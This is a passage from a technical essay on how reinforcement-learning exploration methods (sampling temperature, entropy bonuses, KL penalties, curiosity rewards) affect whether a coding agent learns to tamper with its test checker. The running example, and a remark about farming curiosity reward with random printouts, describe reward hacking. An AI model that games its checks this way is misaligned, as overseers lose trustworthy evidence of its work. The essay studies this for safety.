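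Cooling reverses the weights. At a temperature of 0.6, a sample of the shortcut is 786 times less likely than under the policy, so a full correction gives it a weight of 786. At a learning rate of 0.1, one such sample would reduce the gap by about 157 and reverse the agent's preference. Engineers avoid such jumps by capping the weight, a method called truncated importance sampling, which Yang and colleagues also use. With a cap of 2, a sample of the shortcut reduces the gap by only 0.4, and the agent produces the shortcut about once in 17 million samples. Cold sampling with a capped correction therefore protects the agent more than plain sampling does, while hot sampling with a correction protects it about as much as plain sampling.

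The weights also add noise to training. Yang and colleagues prove that this extra noise, measured by the average squared weight, is smallest at a temperature of 1 and grows as the temperature moves above or below 1. For 100 independent tokens, each with a 1% chance of a slip, the average squared weight is about 1.8 at a temperature of 1.2 and about 2,100 at 2. This gives engineers who use the correction a good reason to stay close to 1, which limits how many exposures they will cause by accident.

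### What temperature does for performance

Most of the recent evidence comes from mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Zhou and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, by GRPO at three fixed temperatures and with several changing ones. These are their average accuracies, in per cent, over six sets of mathematics problems:

| Temperature in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
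| --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 13.2 | 22.4 |
| 0.6 | 27.7 | 37.6 |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 38.5 |
| 1.2 | 29.4 | 39.6 |
| Falling from 1.2 to 0.1 within each answer | 29.4 | 39.7 |
| Learned, one value per answer | 28.3 | 38.8 |
| Learned, token by token | 30.5 | 40.9 |

Reinforcement learning adds 14 to 19 points, while the choice among fixed temperatures changes the result by at most 2. Differences of half a point could be noise between training runs, and the best fixed temperature varied from one problem set to another. At a constant logit gap of 10, an agent begins the shortcut about 4,000 times as often at a temperature of 1.2 as at 0.6, and about five times as often at 1.2 as at 1.0. These figures suggest that lowering the temperature greatly reduces exposures with little loss of skill. The comparison is rough, because training at a different temperature also changes the logits,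 and results from small models on mathematics may not apply well to large agents that write and run code.

Yang and colleagues proposed the falling schedule in the table. They argue that the first tokens of an answer fix its direction, so randomness there can lead to new solutions, while later randomness only spoils the details. In a test on a distilled reasoning model, majority votes were better when answers branched off early than when they branched off late. The schedule beat fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, though the advantage shrank when they sampled 16 answers per problem. Zhou and colleagues report less favourable results, with the falling schedule within 0.1 points of a constant temperature of 1.2.

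For a protected action, the way the temperature changes over an answer matters more than its average. The schedule sets the temperature to max(1 + 1.2 − e^(*t*/*d*), 0.1), where *t* is the position in the answer and *d* starts at 25 and grows by 5 with each training step. At the start of training, the temperature drops below 1 after about 5 tokens and reaches 0.1 after about 19. By step 1,000 it stays above 1 for roughly the first 900 tokens. If the coding agent decides whether to tamper in its opening plan, while the temperature is above 1, the schedule makes exposure more likely. If it decides deep into a long answer, at a temperature of 0.1, its gap of 10 acts like a gap of 100 and it will practically never take the shortcut. Yang and colleagues had to raise the floor to 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model, because colder sampling could lead it to plausible but wrong solutions. At 0.8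 the gap acts like 12.5, which makes the shortcut about one-twelfth as likely as under plain sampling.

The best results in the table come from a small extra network that picks a temperature between 0.6 and 1.5 for each token and learns from the same reward as the model. It raised the temperature on words such as "assume" and "consider", where the reasoning can change direction, and lowered it during calculation. It also kept the model's choices varied for longer. With a fixed temperature, Zhou and colleagues saw this variety collapse early in training, meaning that the logit gaps widened on their own.

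When the temperature is learned rather than fixed, the algorithm reinforces both the tokens in a high-reward answer and the temperatures at which the model sampled them. So if sampling at a high temperature once led the agent to tamper successfully, training would raise both the temperature at the fork and the probability of the shortcut. With a logit gap of 10, the agent would take the shortcut in only about 13 of 10,000 attempts even at the maximum temperature of 1.5, but each success would make the next one more likely.

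## Entropy bonuses and penalties for leaving a reference policy

Random actions and high temperatures change what the agent does during training, but the reward still determines which actions the updates favour. An entropy bonus changes the objective itself by rewarding the policy for spreading probability across actions. A KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a chosen reference policy. At the coding agent's decision point, the bonus weakens the avoidance, while the penalty can preserve it.

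A policy's entropy in a situation *s* measures how unpredictable its choice is there:

*H* = −Σ π(*a* | *s*) · ln π(*a* | *s*), summed over all actions *a*.

Entropy is 0 when the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when all *n* actions are equally likely. At a fork with two paths, the maximum is 0.69. A logit gap of 5 between the paths gives an entropy of 0.04, and a gap of 10 gives 0.0005.

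### What an entropy bonus does at the fork

With a bonus, training maximises the expected reward plus α · *H*. From here on, α is the entropy coefficient and η is the learning rate. If the shortcut pays *D* more than the intended path and the agent takes it with probability *p*, the objective is

1 + *pD* + α*H*(*p*).

The slope of *H* with respect to *p* is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is the logit gap *G*. The slope of the objective is therefore *D* + α*G*, so the bonus works like an extra reward of α*G* for the shortcut. At α = 0.01 and a gap of 10, the extra reward is 0.1. This extra reward grows as the agent avoids the shortcut more strongly. With many actions, the bonus adds α times the negative logarithm of each action's probability to that action's reward.

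Now suppose that the shortcut pays less on average. The checker catches 55% of attempts and gives them nothing, so tampering earns 0.9 and honest work earns 1. Call this backing for the avoidance *c*, here 0.1. The slope becomes α*G* − *c*, and training settles where it is zero, at

*G* = *c*/α.

At α = 0.01 the gap settles at 10. At α = 0.05 it settles at 2, and the agent tampers on 12% of visits even though tampering reduces its reward.

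If the reward is the same on both paths, *c* is 0 and the gap shrinks towards 0. The objective counts reward and entropy but not the agent's motives, so it gives no support to an agent that avoids the shortcut only because of its own values. The entropy bonus alone can't make the agent prefer the shortcut, because the bonus's gradient is zero when the two actions are equally likely. Any extra reward for the shortcut then makes the agent prefer it.

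All this takes time, because the exact gradient multiplies the pull by *p*(1 − *p*). The table shows an avoidance with no backing in reward, at α = 0.01 and η = 0.1, with a separate logit for each action:

| Starting gap | Extra reward for the shortcut | Narrowing on the first visit | Visits until the gap is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.00007 | about 21,000 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0000009 | about 1.2 million |
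| 15 | 0.15 | 0.000000009 | about 120 million |

The extra reward grows in proportion to the gap, but the action's probability falls exponentially, so strong avoidance still lasts longer than weak avoidance. If the shortcut's reward really is 1 higher, the bonus makes little difference. Closing a gap of 10 would take roughly 110,000 visits without the bonus and about a tenth fewer with it.

The bonus changes the policy even without an exposure, because the training code can compute the entropy from the policy's full set of probabilities. Over 10,000 visits at a gap of 10, the bonus narrows the gap by about 0.009, whereas a single exposure with *D* = 1 narrows it by 0.2.

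A bonus of this kind acts only in the situations that the agent visits. Suppose tampering takes five steps, the agent has a gap of 10 at each, and reward is the same whether or not it starts. At first the bonus mostly affects the first step, because the agent rarely reaches the other four. Once the first choice is close to even, the agent reaches the second step on about half its visits, so the second gap takes about twice as long to close, and each later gap takes about twice as long as the one before it. All five would close after about 40 million visits. By sampling alone, the agent would complete the sequence about once in 5 × 10^21 attempts, so an entropy bonus is much more effective than noise at getting an agent through a series of unlikely steps.

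Real networks share parameters between situations, which could speed up the bonus's effect. A network can raise its entropy everywhere by shrinking all its logits by a common factor, which is equivalent to raising the sampling temperature. A factor of 0.8 would reduce a logit gap of 10 to 8 and make exposures about seven times as frequent, even if the fork itself added almost nothing to the bonus.

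### When future entropy counts as reward

The bonus described so far rewards randomness in the agent's current choice and doesn't depend on where an action leads. PPO includes this bonus as a term in its training loss. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead adds the entropy of every later decision to the return, so the agent also learns to seek situations in which it will have many good options. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm common in robot control, works this way.

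Let *Q* be the value of an action, counting its reward and all later reward and entropy. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to e^(*Q*/α), so the gap between two actions' log probabilities is the difference in their *Q* values divided by α. For a single decision with no later steps, this gap is again *c*/α.

A longer task can give a very different result. Suppose the honest path needs 100 more steps, with only one action that works at each. After tampering, the quality of the code no longer matters, so ten actions are equally good at each of the 100 steps. At α = 0.01, the entropy of those choices adds 100 × ln 10 × 0.01, or about 2.3, to the maximum-entropy objective. Maximum-entropy learning would therefore favour tampering even if it lowered the reward by a full point, whereas the per-state bonus would at most make the agent indifferent if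 the rewards were equal.

An entropy bonus can also strengthen an agent's avoidance of tampering. If the checker ends the task when it catches tampering, the agent loses the entropy bonus from all the steps that would have followed. With two equally good ways to do each of 100 honest steps, those steps add about 0.7 in entropy bonus. The bonus favors the path that leaves more good options open, but an agent that has never tampered can only guess which path that is from similar situations.

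Training for language models mostly uses the per-state form. Yang and colleagues list both forms in their survey but find that training a language model with soft actor-critic's method, passing gradients through a learned value function, is still unexplored.

### Holding the policy near a reference

Entropy also measures how close a policy is to choosing at random. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy π from a reference policy is

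KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(*a*) · ln(π(*a*) / π_ref(*a*)).

The KL divergence of a policy from a reference policy is 0 when the two agree and grows as they become more different. If the reference picks uniformly among *n* actions, the divergence is ln *n* − *H*, where *H* is the policy's entropy. An entropy bonus is therefore a penalty for departing from the uniform policy. For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the uniform policy produces gibberish.

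With a better reference, the same kind of term protects existing behaviour. Engineers commonly use a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where β sets the weight of the penalty. If *G* is the gap in the reference and *g* is the current gap, the slope at the fork is *D* − β(*G* − *g*), and training settles at

*g* = *G* − *D*/β.

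For a reference gap of 10 and a shortcut that pays 1 more than honest work:

| Weight β | Final gap | The agent takes the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | once in 8,100 visits |
| 0.5 | 8 | once in 3,000 visits |
| 0.2 | 5 | once in 149 visits |
| 0.1 | 0 | on half of visits |
| 0.05 | −10 | almost always |

The agent keeps avoiding the shortcut only if β exceeds *D*/*G*, here 0.1. Always taking the shortcut would gain 1 in reward but incur a penalty of about 10β, because the reference policy gives it a probability of e^(−10). The gain is larger than the penalty when β is below 0.1.

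The KL penalty limits how far the change can go, however long training continues, whereas a low probability only delays it. The penalty has no effect at first, because the policy starts at the reference, and it grows stronger as the gap narrows. At β = 0.2, it stops the change at a gap of 5.

But the protection has several weaknesses. At a gap of 5 the agent still tampers on 0.7% of visits, and each time the reward may strengthen a motive that also operates elsewhere. The penalty constrains only action probabilities in visited situations, so the agent's motives could change while its actions there stay close to the reference. It also preserves whatever the reference does. If the earlier model had a gap of only 3, β would have to exceed 0.33. If the agent acquired its avoidance after the copy was made, the penalty pulls it back towards the older, weaker gap. Finally, the penalty discourages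 a good new idea, such as an unusual proof step with a gap of 10 and an advantage of 1, as much as a shortcut with the same gap and advantage.

The threshold for β also depends on how rewards are scaled. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so with groups of eight the effective difference in reward is about 2 to 2.6, however small the real difference is. This raises the threshold for a gap of 10 to roughly β = 0.2. With unscaled rewards, the threshold for a shortcut with a reward of 1.01 would be only β = 0.001.

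The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters. The reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), weights each action by its probability under the reference policy, which is almost zero for the shortcut. With this divergence, the gap settles at 5 instead of 9 when β = 1, and keeping it above 0 requires a β of about 0.5 instead of 0.1.

When an objective contains both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, the gap settles at (β*G* − *D*)/(α + β). The bonus shrinks the gap but can't change its sign. At β = 0.2, adding a bonus with α = 0.01 moves the gap from 5 to about 4.8.

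### Entropy collapse in language models

Engineers add entropy bonuses to language model training because entropy tends to fall steeply without them, a pattern known as entropy collapse. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, more than 93% of each had occurred.

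They also found that performance *R* closely followed the curve

*R* = *b* − *a* · e^*H*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches 0, performance reaches its ceiling, *b* − *a*. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the performance 200 steps later with average errors of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

Cui and colleagues start from the policy-gradient rule that an action's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage (how much better than average it did). Entropy therefore falls when an already common action does well, because that action becomes even more common, and rises when a rare action does well, because the probabilities become more even. They show that the change in entropy is approximately the negative covariance between an action's log-probability and its probability-weighted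 advantage. This covariance stayed positive throughout their runs, so entropy kept falling. On this account, the first successes of a shortcut would raise entropy at the fork, and entropy would fall again only once the shortcut had become the usual choice.

Entropy collapse should strengthen an existing avoidance, since the usual actions become more dominant and exposures rarer. It would equally entrench tampering if the agent had begun to tamper early. But the evidence concerns average entropy over whole answers, to which an avoided action contributes almost nothing. If the gap at one token in a 1,000-token answer fell from 10 to 5, the chance of tampering would rise 150-fold while the average entropy rose by only 0.00004, so an engineer who watched only the average would miss the change.

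The effect also varies with the situation. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. Its entropy also fell on prompts from other fields, but less steeply than on mathematics prompts. The collapse may therefore do less to strengthen an avoidance that matters outside the training tasks.

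Jin and colleagues dispute the idea that a model must give up entropy to improve. They used an entropy bonus whose coefficient rises by a fixed step whenever entropy is below a target and falls by the same step whenever it is above. The bonus applies only below the target, which they set to the model's entropy before training. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then climbed back and hovered around the target. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems kept improving and ended higher than in the run without a bonus, where it levelled off early.

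They also found that the link between entropy and performance depended on the task. During mathematics training, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was 0.42 on those competition problems but −0.89 on a programming benchmark. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to a similar conflict in earlier work, where some researchers try to prevent entropy collapse while others deliberately minimise entropy and also report better performance. So the curve Cui and colleagues fitted can't be a universal law, and they note that other training set-ups have shown different patterns.

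An adaptive coefficient also makes avoidance harder to predict. The gap settles at *c*/α, but α now depends on the average entropy of all the other tokens. If the model becomes very certain in its routine calculations, the controller raises α everywhere, including at the fork.

### What training recipes do

A fixed coefficient is difficult to choose. Jin and colleagues explain that entropy still collapses if the coefficient is too small and rises sharply if it is too large. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes from the work of Cui and colleagues that a fixed coefficient is not enough to prevent collapse.

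The clearest demonstration comes from *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the French AI company Mistral trained its first reasoning models. In one failed experiment, the company trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an entropy bonus. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained only on mathematics problems, but rose out of control with the same coefficient on a mixture of mathematics and programming problems.

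One possible reason is that, under the formula *c*/α, each choice settles at a level that depends on how strongly the reward favors it, so the same coefficient can be too weak for one dataset and too strong for another. The experiment tracked average entropy, not any particular avoided action, but such an explosion means gaps are narrowing across much of the policy. A coefficient that leaves an avoidance intact in a small trial could therefore erode it when engineers add new kinds of task.

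Rastogi and colleagues dropped the bonus and instead raised GRPO's upper clipping limit from the common 20% to between 26% and 28%, adjusting it by hand to keep entropy steady. For a smaller model that started with much lower entropy, they used 30%. Jin and colleagues compared several limits and found that 28% prevented entropy collapse and raised entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern that clipping increases in probability lowers entropy, while clipping decreases in probability raises it.

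Unlike an entropy bonus, a higher limit does nothing until the agent takes the avoided action, so an avoidance with no exposures stays intact. Once exposures happen, each one can change the policy more. With a limit of 28%, a gap of 10 closes in about 40 rounds that contain an exposure, compared with about 55 at 20%. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) points out that the method can't work when training makes only one update per batch of answers, because the policy has not yet moved and there is nothing to clip.

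*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small entropy term to the advantage of each token the model produced and leaves the loss unchanged. The term is larger where the model was uncertain, and no gradient flows through the entropy. It strengthens whatever the model sampled at uncertain moments and doesn't flatten the policy. At a gap of 10, with the paper's coefficient of 0.4, it would add at most about 0.0002 to the shortcut's advantage, so it should leave a strong avoidance almost unchanged. Models trained this way solved more problems, especially when they had many attempts at each.

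Results at small scale have been just as unsteady. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook based on runs with one or a few graphics processors, describes five versions of a search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. In the fourth, raising the clipping limit alone was not enough. The fifth used Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that blocks the gradient for some of the tokens that drive entropy down, and entropy settled into smaller and smaller oscillations. The survey by Yang and colleagues notes that models have achieved strong results both with and without an entropy bonus, and concludes that the bonus's value depends heavily on context.

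The GRPO objective that Mistral started from included the KL penalty, but many recipes have since removed it. Rastogi and colleagues removed it because the policy moved far from the reference anyway, and storing and running a second copy of the model took more computation than it was worth. They also expected a reasoning model to write very differently from the original, so they thought the penalty mainly hindered training. They tried a moving reference, a running average of the model's recent weights, but found it simpler to adjust the clipping. Cui and colleagues left the penalty out by default, and Cheng and colleagues treat it as optional.

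A moving reference would protect an agent's avoidance less than a fixed one would. If the reference catches up with the policy after every round, the penalty limits the change in each round to *D*/β but does not limit the total change. With β = 1 and *D* = 1, a gap of 10 could disappear in ten rounds if exposures were frequent enough.

The argument for keeping the penalty is the one most relevant to the safety concern. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports the view of Liu and colleagues that the penalty preserves entropy and keeps the policy near a stable reference, which reduces overfitting to misleading reward signals. A shortcut that earns more reward than doing the task as intended is one such signal. Mathematics problems with reliable checkers contain few of these signals, so experiments on them measure how much the penalty hinders learning but show little of this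 benefit.

Some recipes also drop groups of answers that all earn the same reward (Cui et al.; Rastogi et al.). If all eight answers in a group take the intended path and succeed, the group is left out of the loss, so an entropy bonus can't weaken the avoidance there and a KL penalty can't restore it. Groups that contain an exposure stay in, because their rewards differ.

A KL term may not protect anything, either. KL-Cov, the other method from Cui and colleagues, penalises only the few tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists the settings as 0.02% of tokens and a weight of 1, with the policy that produced the current batch of answers as the reference. The documentation of the training library verl reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.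 But the tokens that KL-Cov restrains are common ones that did well. A shortcut that the agent almost never takes, but that earns a high reward, has a strongly negative covariance. KL-Cov would therefore slow the reinforcement of the honest habit but not of the shortcut.

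## Novelty and curiosity rewards

An entropy bonus works only in situations the agent already visits, but a novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations it has rarely visited or can't yet predict. Researchers call this extra reward intrinsic because the training program itself generates it, and they call the reward for the task extrinsic.

An agent that explores through random noise takes the shortcut no more often than any other disfavoured action. A novelty bonus is largest for whatever the agent has tried least, so if the agent keeps avoiding an option while the others become familiar, the avoided option eventually has the highest bonus.

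### Counting visits

The simplest bonus is *b*/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given situation and *b* sets the size. The square root comes from statistics, since the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an algorithm by Strehl and Littman from 2008 that gives each action the value

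estimated reward + γ · (expected value of the next situation) + *b*/√*N*

and lets the agent pick the highest total. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later reward count for less.

Suppose the agent estimates that the shortcut is worth *c* less than the intended path. It has taken the intended path so often that the bonus there is practically zero, so it tries the shortcut as long as the shortcut's bonus, *b*/√*N*, is larger than *c*. This lasts for about (*b*/*c*)² tries. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, the agent takes the shortcut about 25 times, almost immediately. An agent that chose between the two paths at random 1% of the time would need about 5,000 choices to take the shortcut as often.

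If each of these exposures also narrows the policy's logit gap by 0.2, as in the running example, a gap of 10 falls to 5. Other deficits, with *b* = 1, give very different results:

| Learned deficit *c* | Visits before the bonus is too small | Gap afterwards | The policy then takes the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 9.8 | once in 18,000 visits |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9.2 | once in 9,900 visits |
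| 0.2 | 25 | 5 | once in 149 visits |
| 0.1 | 100 | none (closed after about 50) | on most visits |

The table is for an estimate that stays wrong throughout. If each visit instead removes a tenth of the error, as in the earlier example of a wrong value estimate, an estimate of 0.8 rises above 1 after two visits, and the agent then prefers the shortcut without any bonus.

The value of a situation includes the bonuses that can be reached from it, so the agent also learns to take unattractive steps to reach something new. In the earlier five-step tampering case, with ten actions at each step, random choice succeeded once in ten billion attempts. An agent that returns to the last untried action each time needs at most about 50 attempts, if wrong actions lead back to familiar situations and the bonus outweighs the deficit.

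These figures hold only if the agent adds the bonus to its estimates before it acts. Policy-gradient algorithms usually give the bonus only when the agent reaches a state, like any other reward. With a gap of 10, the agent therefore still needs about 22,000 visits to reach its first exposure. A bonus of 1 then doubles the effect of that exposure if the shortcut's reward is 1 higher than the reward for honest work. Even if the shortcut's reward is no higher, the bonuses from the first 25 exposures would narrow the gap by about 1.7.

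### Situations that never repeat

Counting fails when no situation occurs twice, as with video game screens. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count from a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before seeing it once more and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

*N̂* = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

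The formula comes from requiring that one more sighting of a screen raise its count by exactly one. If ρ is 0.001 and ρ′ is 0.002, the pseudo-count is about 1, out of an implied total of about 1,000 screens. A familiar screen hardly changes the model, so ρ′ is close to ρ and the pseudo-count is large.

The bonus in their experiments was 0.05/√(*N̂* + 0.01), where *N̂* is a screen's pseudo-count. This gives a bonus of 0.5 at a pseudo-count of 0, about 0.05 at 1 and 0.005 at 100. They tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps where rewards are so rare that most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, their agent consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run reached 6,600 points.

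A screen's pseudo-count also rises when the agent sees similar screens. In the game *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side rose slightly while the chicken only stood waiting, because the screens look alike. For a coding agent, editing the test file may look much like editing any other file, and tampering would then count as partly familiar and earn a smaller bonus. A place the agent has avoided gets the full bonus if it looks unlike anything the agent has seen.

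### Curiosity as prediction error

Another approach rewards the agent for being surprised. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, train a network to predict the next situation from the current one and the agent's action, and pay the agent in proportion to the squared error:

bonus ∝ ½ ‖φ̂(*s*′) − φ(*s*′)‖².

Here φ(*s*′) is a list of features that describes the next situation, and φ̂(*s*′) is the network's prediction of those features. If the network had to predict every pixel, it would keep failing to predict the movement of leaves in the wind. Pathak and colleagues therefore train the features for a different task, working out from two successive screens what action the agent took. The leaves' movement doesn't help with this task, so the features tend to omit it.

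In a maze from the game *Doom*, where the only reward lay about 350 steps from the start, the ordinary agent never succeeded, while the curious one reached a perfect score in two of its three runs. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that it learned this because dying early would have limited it to a small part of the game.

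A curious agent may be careful for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments and removed the signal that marks the end of a game. For such an agent, they write, death is a transition like any other, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents did avoid dying, because it sent them back to the start, which they could already predict.

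### Random network distillation

A related paper by an overlapping team, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, uses a simpler prediction task. One network, the target, has random weights that never change. A second network learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens the agent has seen. The bonus for a screen *x* is the remaining error,

‖f̂(*x*) − f(*x*)‖²,

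where f is the target and f̂ the learner. The error is small on screens like those in training and large on unfamiliar ones, so it serves as a count without counting.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same training algorithm (PPO) without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. One long run visited all 24 rooms. The bonus made little difference in some other games, and in *Pitfall!* the agent found no positive reward with or without it.

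Once Burda and colleagues' agents had collected all the reward they could get reliably, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states might attract the agent because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in its experience. If that is right, the mechanism that attracted these agents to danger would also attract a coding agent to its shortcut. The explanation is a guess that they did not test against others, and in these games an agent that dies only has to restart.

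The method handles what Burda and colleagues call local exploration, such as whether to touch a particular object or leave it alone. It rarely found the plan needed to finish the first level, which requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors for an immediate reward. The bonus is therefore well suited to overcoming an agent's avoidance of a single forbidden command, which is a local choice, but much less likely to lead the agent to a shortcut that needs a long plan with early sacrifices.

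### Fading bonuses and unchanged optima

Whether a novelty bonus fades permanently depends on its design, so we can't assume that training will end where it would have ended without the bonus. In network distillation, the bonus fades because the learning network eventually adapts to everything, which *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists among the method's serious drawbacks. The theory of pseudo-counts, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) explains, requires a density model whose learning rate falls over time. With a constant rate *a*, the pseudo-count becomes ρ(1 − *a*)/*a*, where ρ is the probability the model assigns to a situation, so it depends on how common that situation has been lately. If the agent stops visiting a situation, it becomes novel again and its bonus recovers.

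A more formal version of the reply uses potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward of the form

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

never changes which policy is best. Here Φ, the potential, assigns a number to every situation. If γ is 1, the terms cancel along any path, so the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends, and walking in a circle earns nothing.

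An ordinary novelty bonus lacks this form, because an agent that circles through rarely visited rooms earns some bonus on every lap. With *b* = 1, the ten-thousandth visit to a room earns only 0.01, but the 10,000 visits together earn about 200. In general, the policy that maximises task reward plus bonus need not maximise task reward.

Even if the guarantee held exactly, it would not protect the coding agent, because the best policy under the reward function is to tamper. The agent was safe only because training had not reached that policy, and shaping can change how soon it does. Let Φ be 1 while the test file is open and 0 otherwise, so that opening the file earns 1 and closing it loses 1. These rewards sum to zero, but a learner that updates after each step receives the gain first, so for a while it opens the file more often. Each time, it could tamper on its next step. If it does and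 earns 2 from the checker, that reward keeps reinforcing tampering after the shaping rewards have cancelled out.

The same applies to a bonus that has faded. It needs to last only until the agent has found the shortcut's own reward. With a baseline, honest work barely restores the gap, so a gap that has fallen from 10 to 5 stays near 5. The bonus is also usually largest early in training, before the agent has the foresight to protect itself.

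### Whether novelty-seeking outlasts the bonus

Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A novelty bonus rewards the agent thousands of times for seeking unfamiliar situations, so it might give the agent a general desire for novelty. That desire would itself be value drift. It would also weaken the agent's later avoidance of experiences that would change its values, because the agent would now want to try unfamiliar things.

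The best evidence comes from Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent, which they trained on the first level with curiosity as its only reward. Without further training, it covered an average distance of 319 on the third level, compared with 42 for an agent trained from scratch on that level for more than three times as long. It covered only 32 on the second level, which takes place at night and looks different. When they continued training the agent on the third level, still with curiosity alone, it reached a point it could not pass, and nothing there surprised it any more. With almost no reward, its policy slowly degenerated, and its average distance fell to 98.

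The behaviour lasted without a bonus while the weights stayed fixed, but faded when training continued with almost nothing to reinforce it. It is hard to tell whether the lasting behaviour was novelty-seeking, because running right and jumping works well on most Mario levels even for a player that isn't looking for anything new. After a phase of exploration, training usually continues with a task reward, which would preserve the habit wherever novelty-seeking happens to help with the task.

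The noisy-television problem is a better test because an agent can keep finding novelty in it without making progress. The agent is rewarded for prediction error and finds a television that switches to a random channel at each button press. Even a perfect model can't predict the next channel, so the reward never fades. With 20 equally likely channels, the average surprise is ln 20, or about 3, per press. If the bonus has a weight of 0.01, about 33 presses give as much reward as reaching a goal worth 1.

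In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 at the far end, and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent never found the goal. With the bonus and no television, it usually learned to reach the goal every time, but adding the television slowed learning drastically. Features trained to ignore what the agent can't affect didn't prevent this, because the agent could change the channel.

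The problem also arises by accident. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the emulator sometimes repeats the last action, so an agent near the edge of a room can't tell whether one more step will take it across. An agent with a forward-prediction bonus moved back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. Random network distillation avoids this problem because its target is a deterministic function of the current screen. A coding agent could generate its own unpredictable observations by running a program that prints random numbers, which a designer would call reward hacking.

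With enough time, some of the agents in the maze learned to reach the goal consistently, even though the television still gave them a bonus. This is evidence against a fixed preference for unpredictable things, at least in small networks with a clear goal. A more direct test would be to switch off the bonus after training, freeze the weights, and put a television in a new maze. If the agent still went to the television, it would have learned a motive that persists without the reward.

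### Constraining the bonus

Engineers' usual complaint about novelty bonuses is that they distract the agent. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared agents on 61 Atari games and found that one with the distillation bonus had only a 0.49 probability of beating one trained on task reward alone. The bonus helped in games like *Montezuma's Revenge* and hurt in easier ones.

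Chen and colleagues' remedy requires the exploring policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so the algorithm trains two policies side by side. One maximises task reward, and the other, the exploring policy, maximises the sum of the bonus and (1 + *w*) times the task reward. The algorithm raises *w* when the exploring policy earns less task reward than the other policy and lowers *w* when it earns more. The probability of beating task reward alone rose to 0.65. The method also beat a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule, partly because some games needed more exploration late in training. The gains were less consistent with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus, for reasons that Chen and colleagues leave open.

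This constraint suppresses detours that lose task reward. At the fork, these would include tampering attempts that the checker catches, but the constraint allows successful attempts because they raise task reward. Once the partner policy has learned to tamper, the constraint requires the exploring policy to match the partner's reward of 2. The method might still reduce exposures in ordinary work, since it weakens the bonus wherever exploring lowers task reward.

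### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Counting works badly for language models. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried sorting a model's answers into cells by their content and rewarding those in rarely used cells, but most answers landed in the same few cells. They turned to the model's own surprise. For an answer of *T* tokens, the bonus is

*B* = −(1/*T*) Σ log π(token | the text before it),

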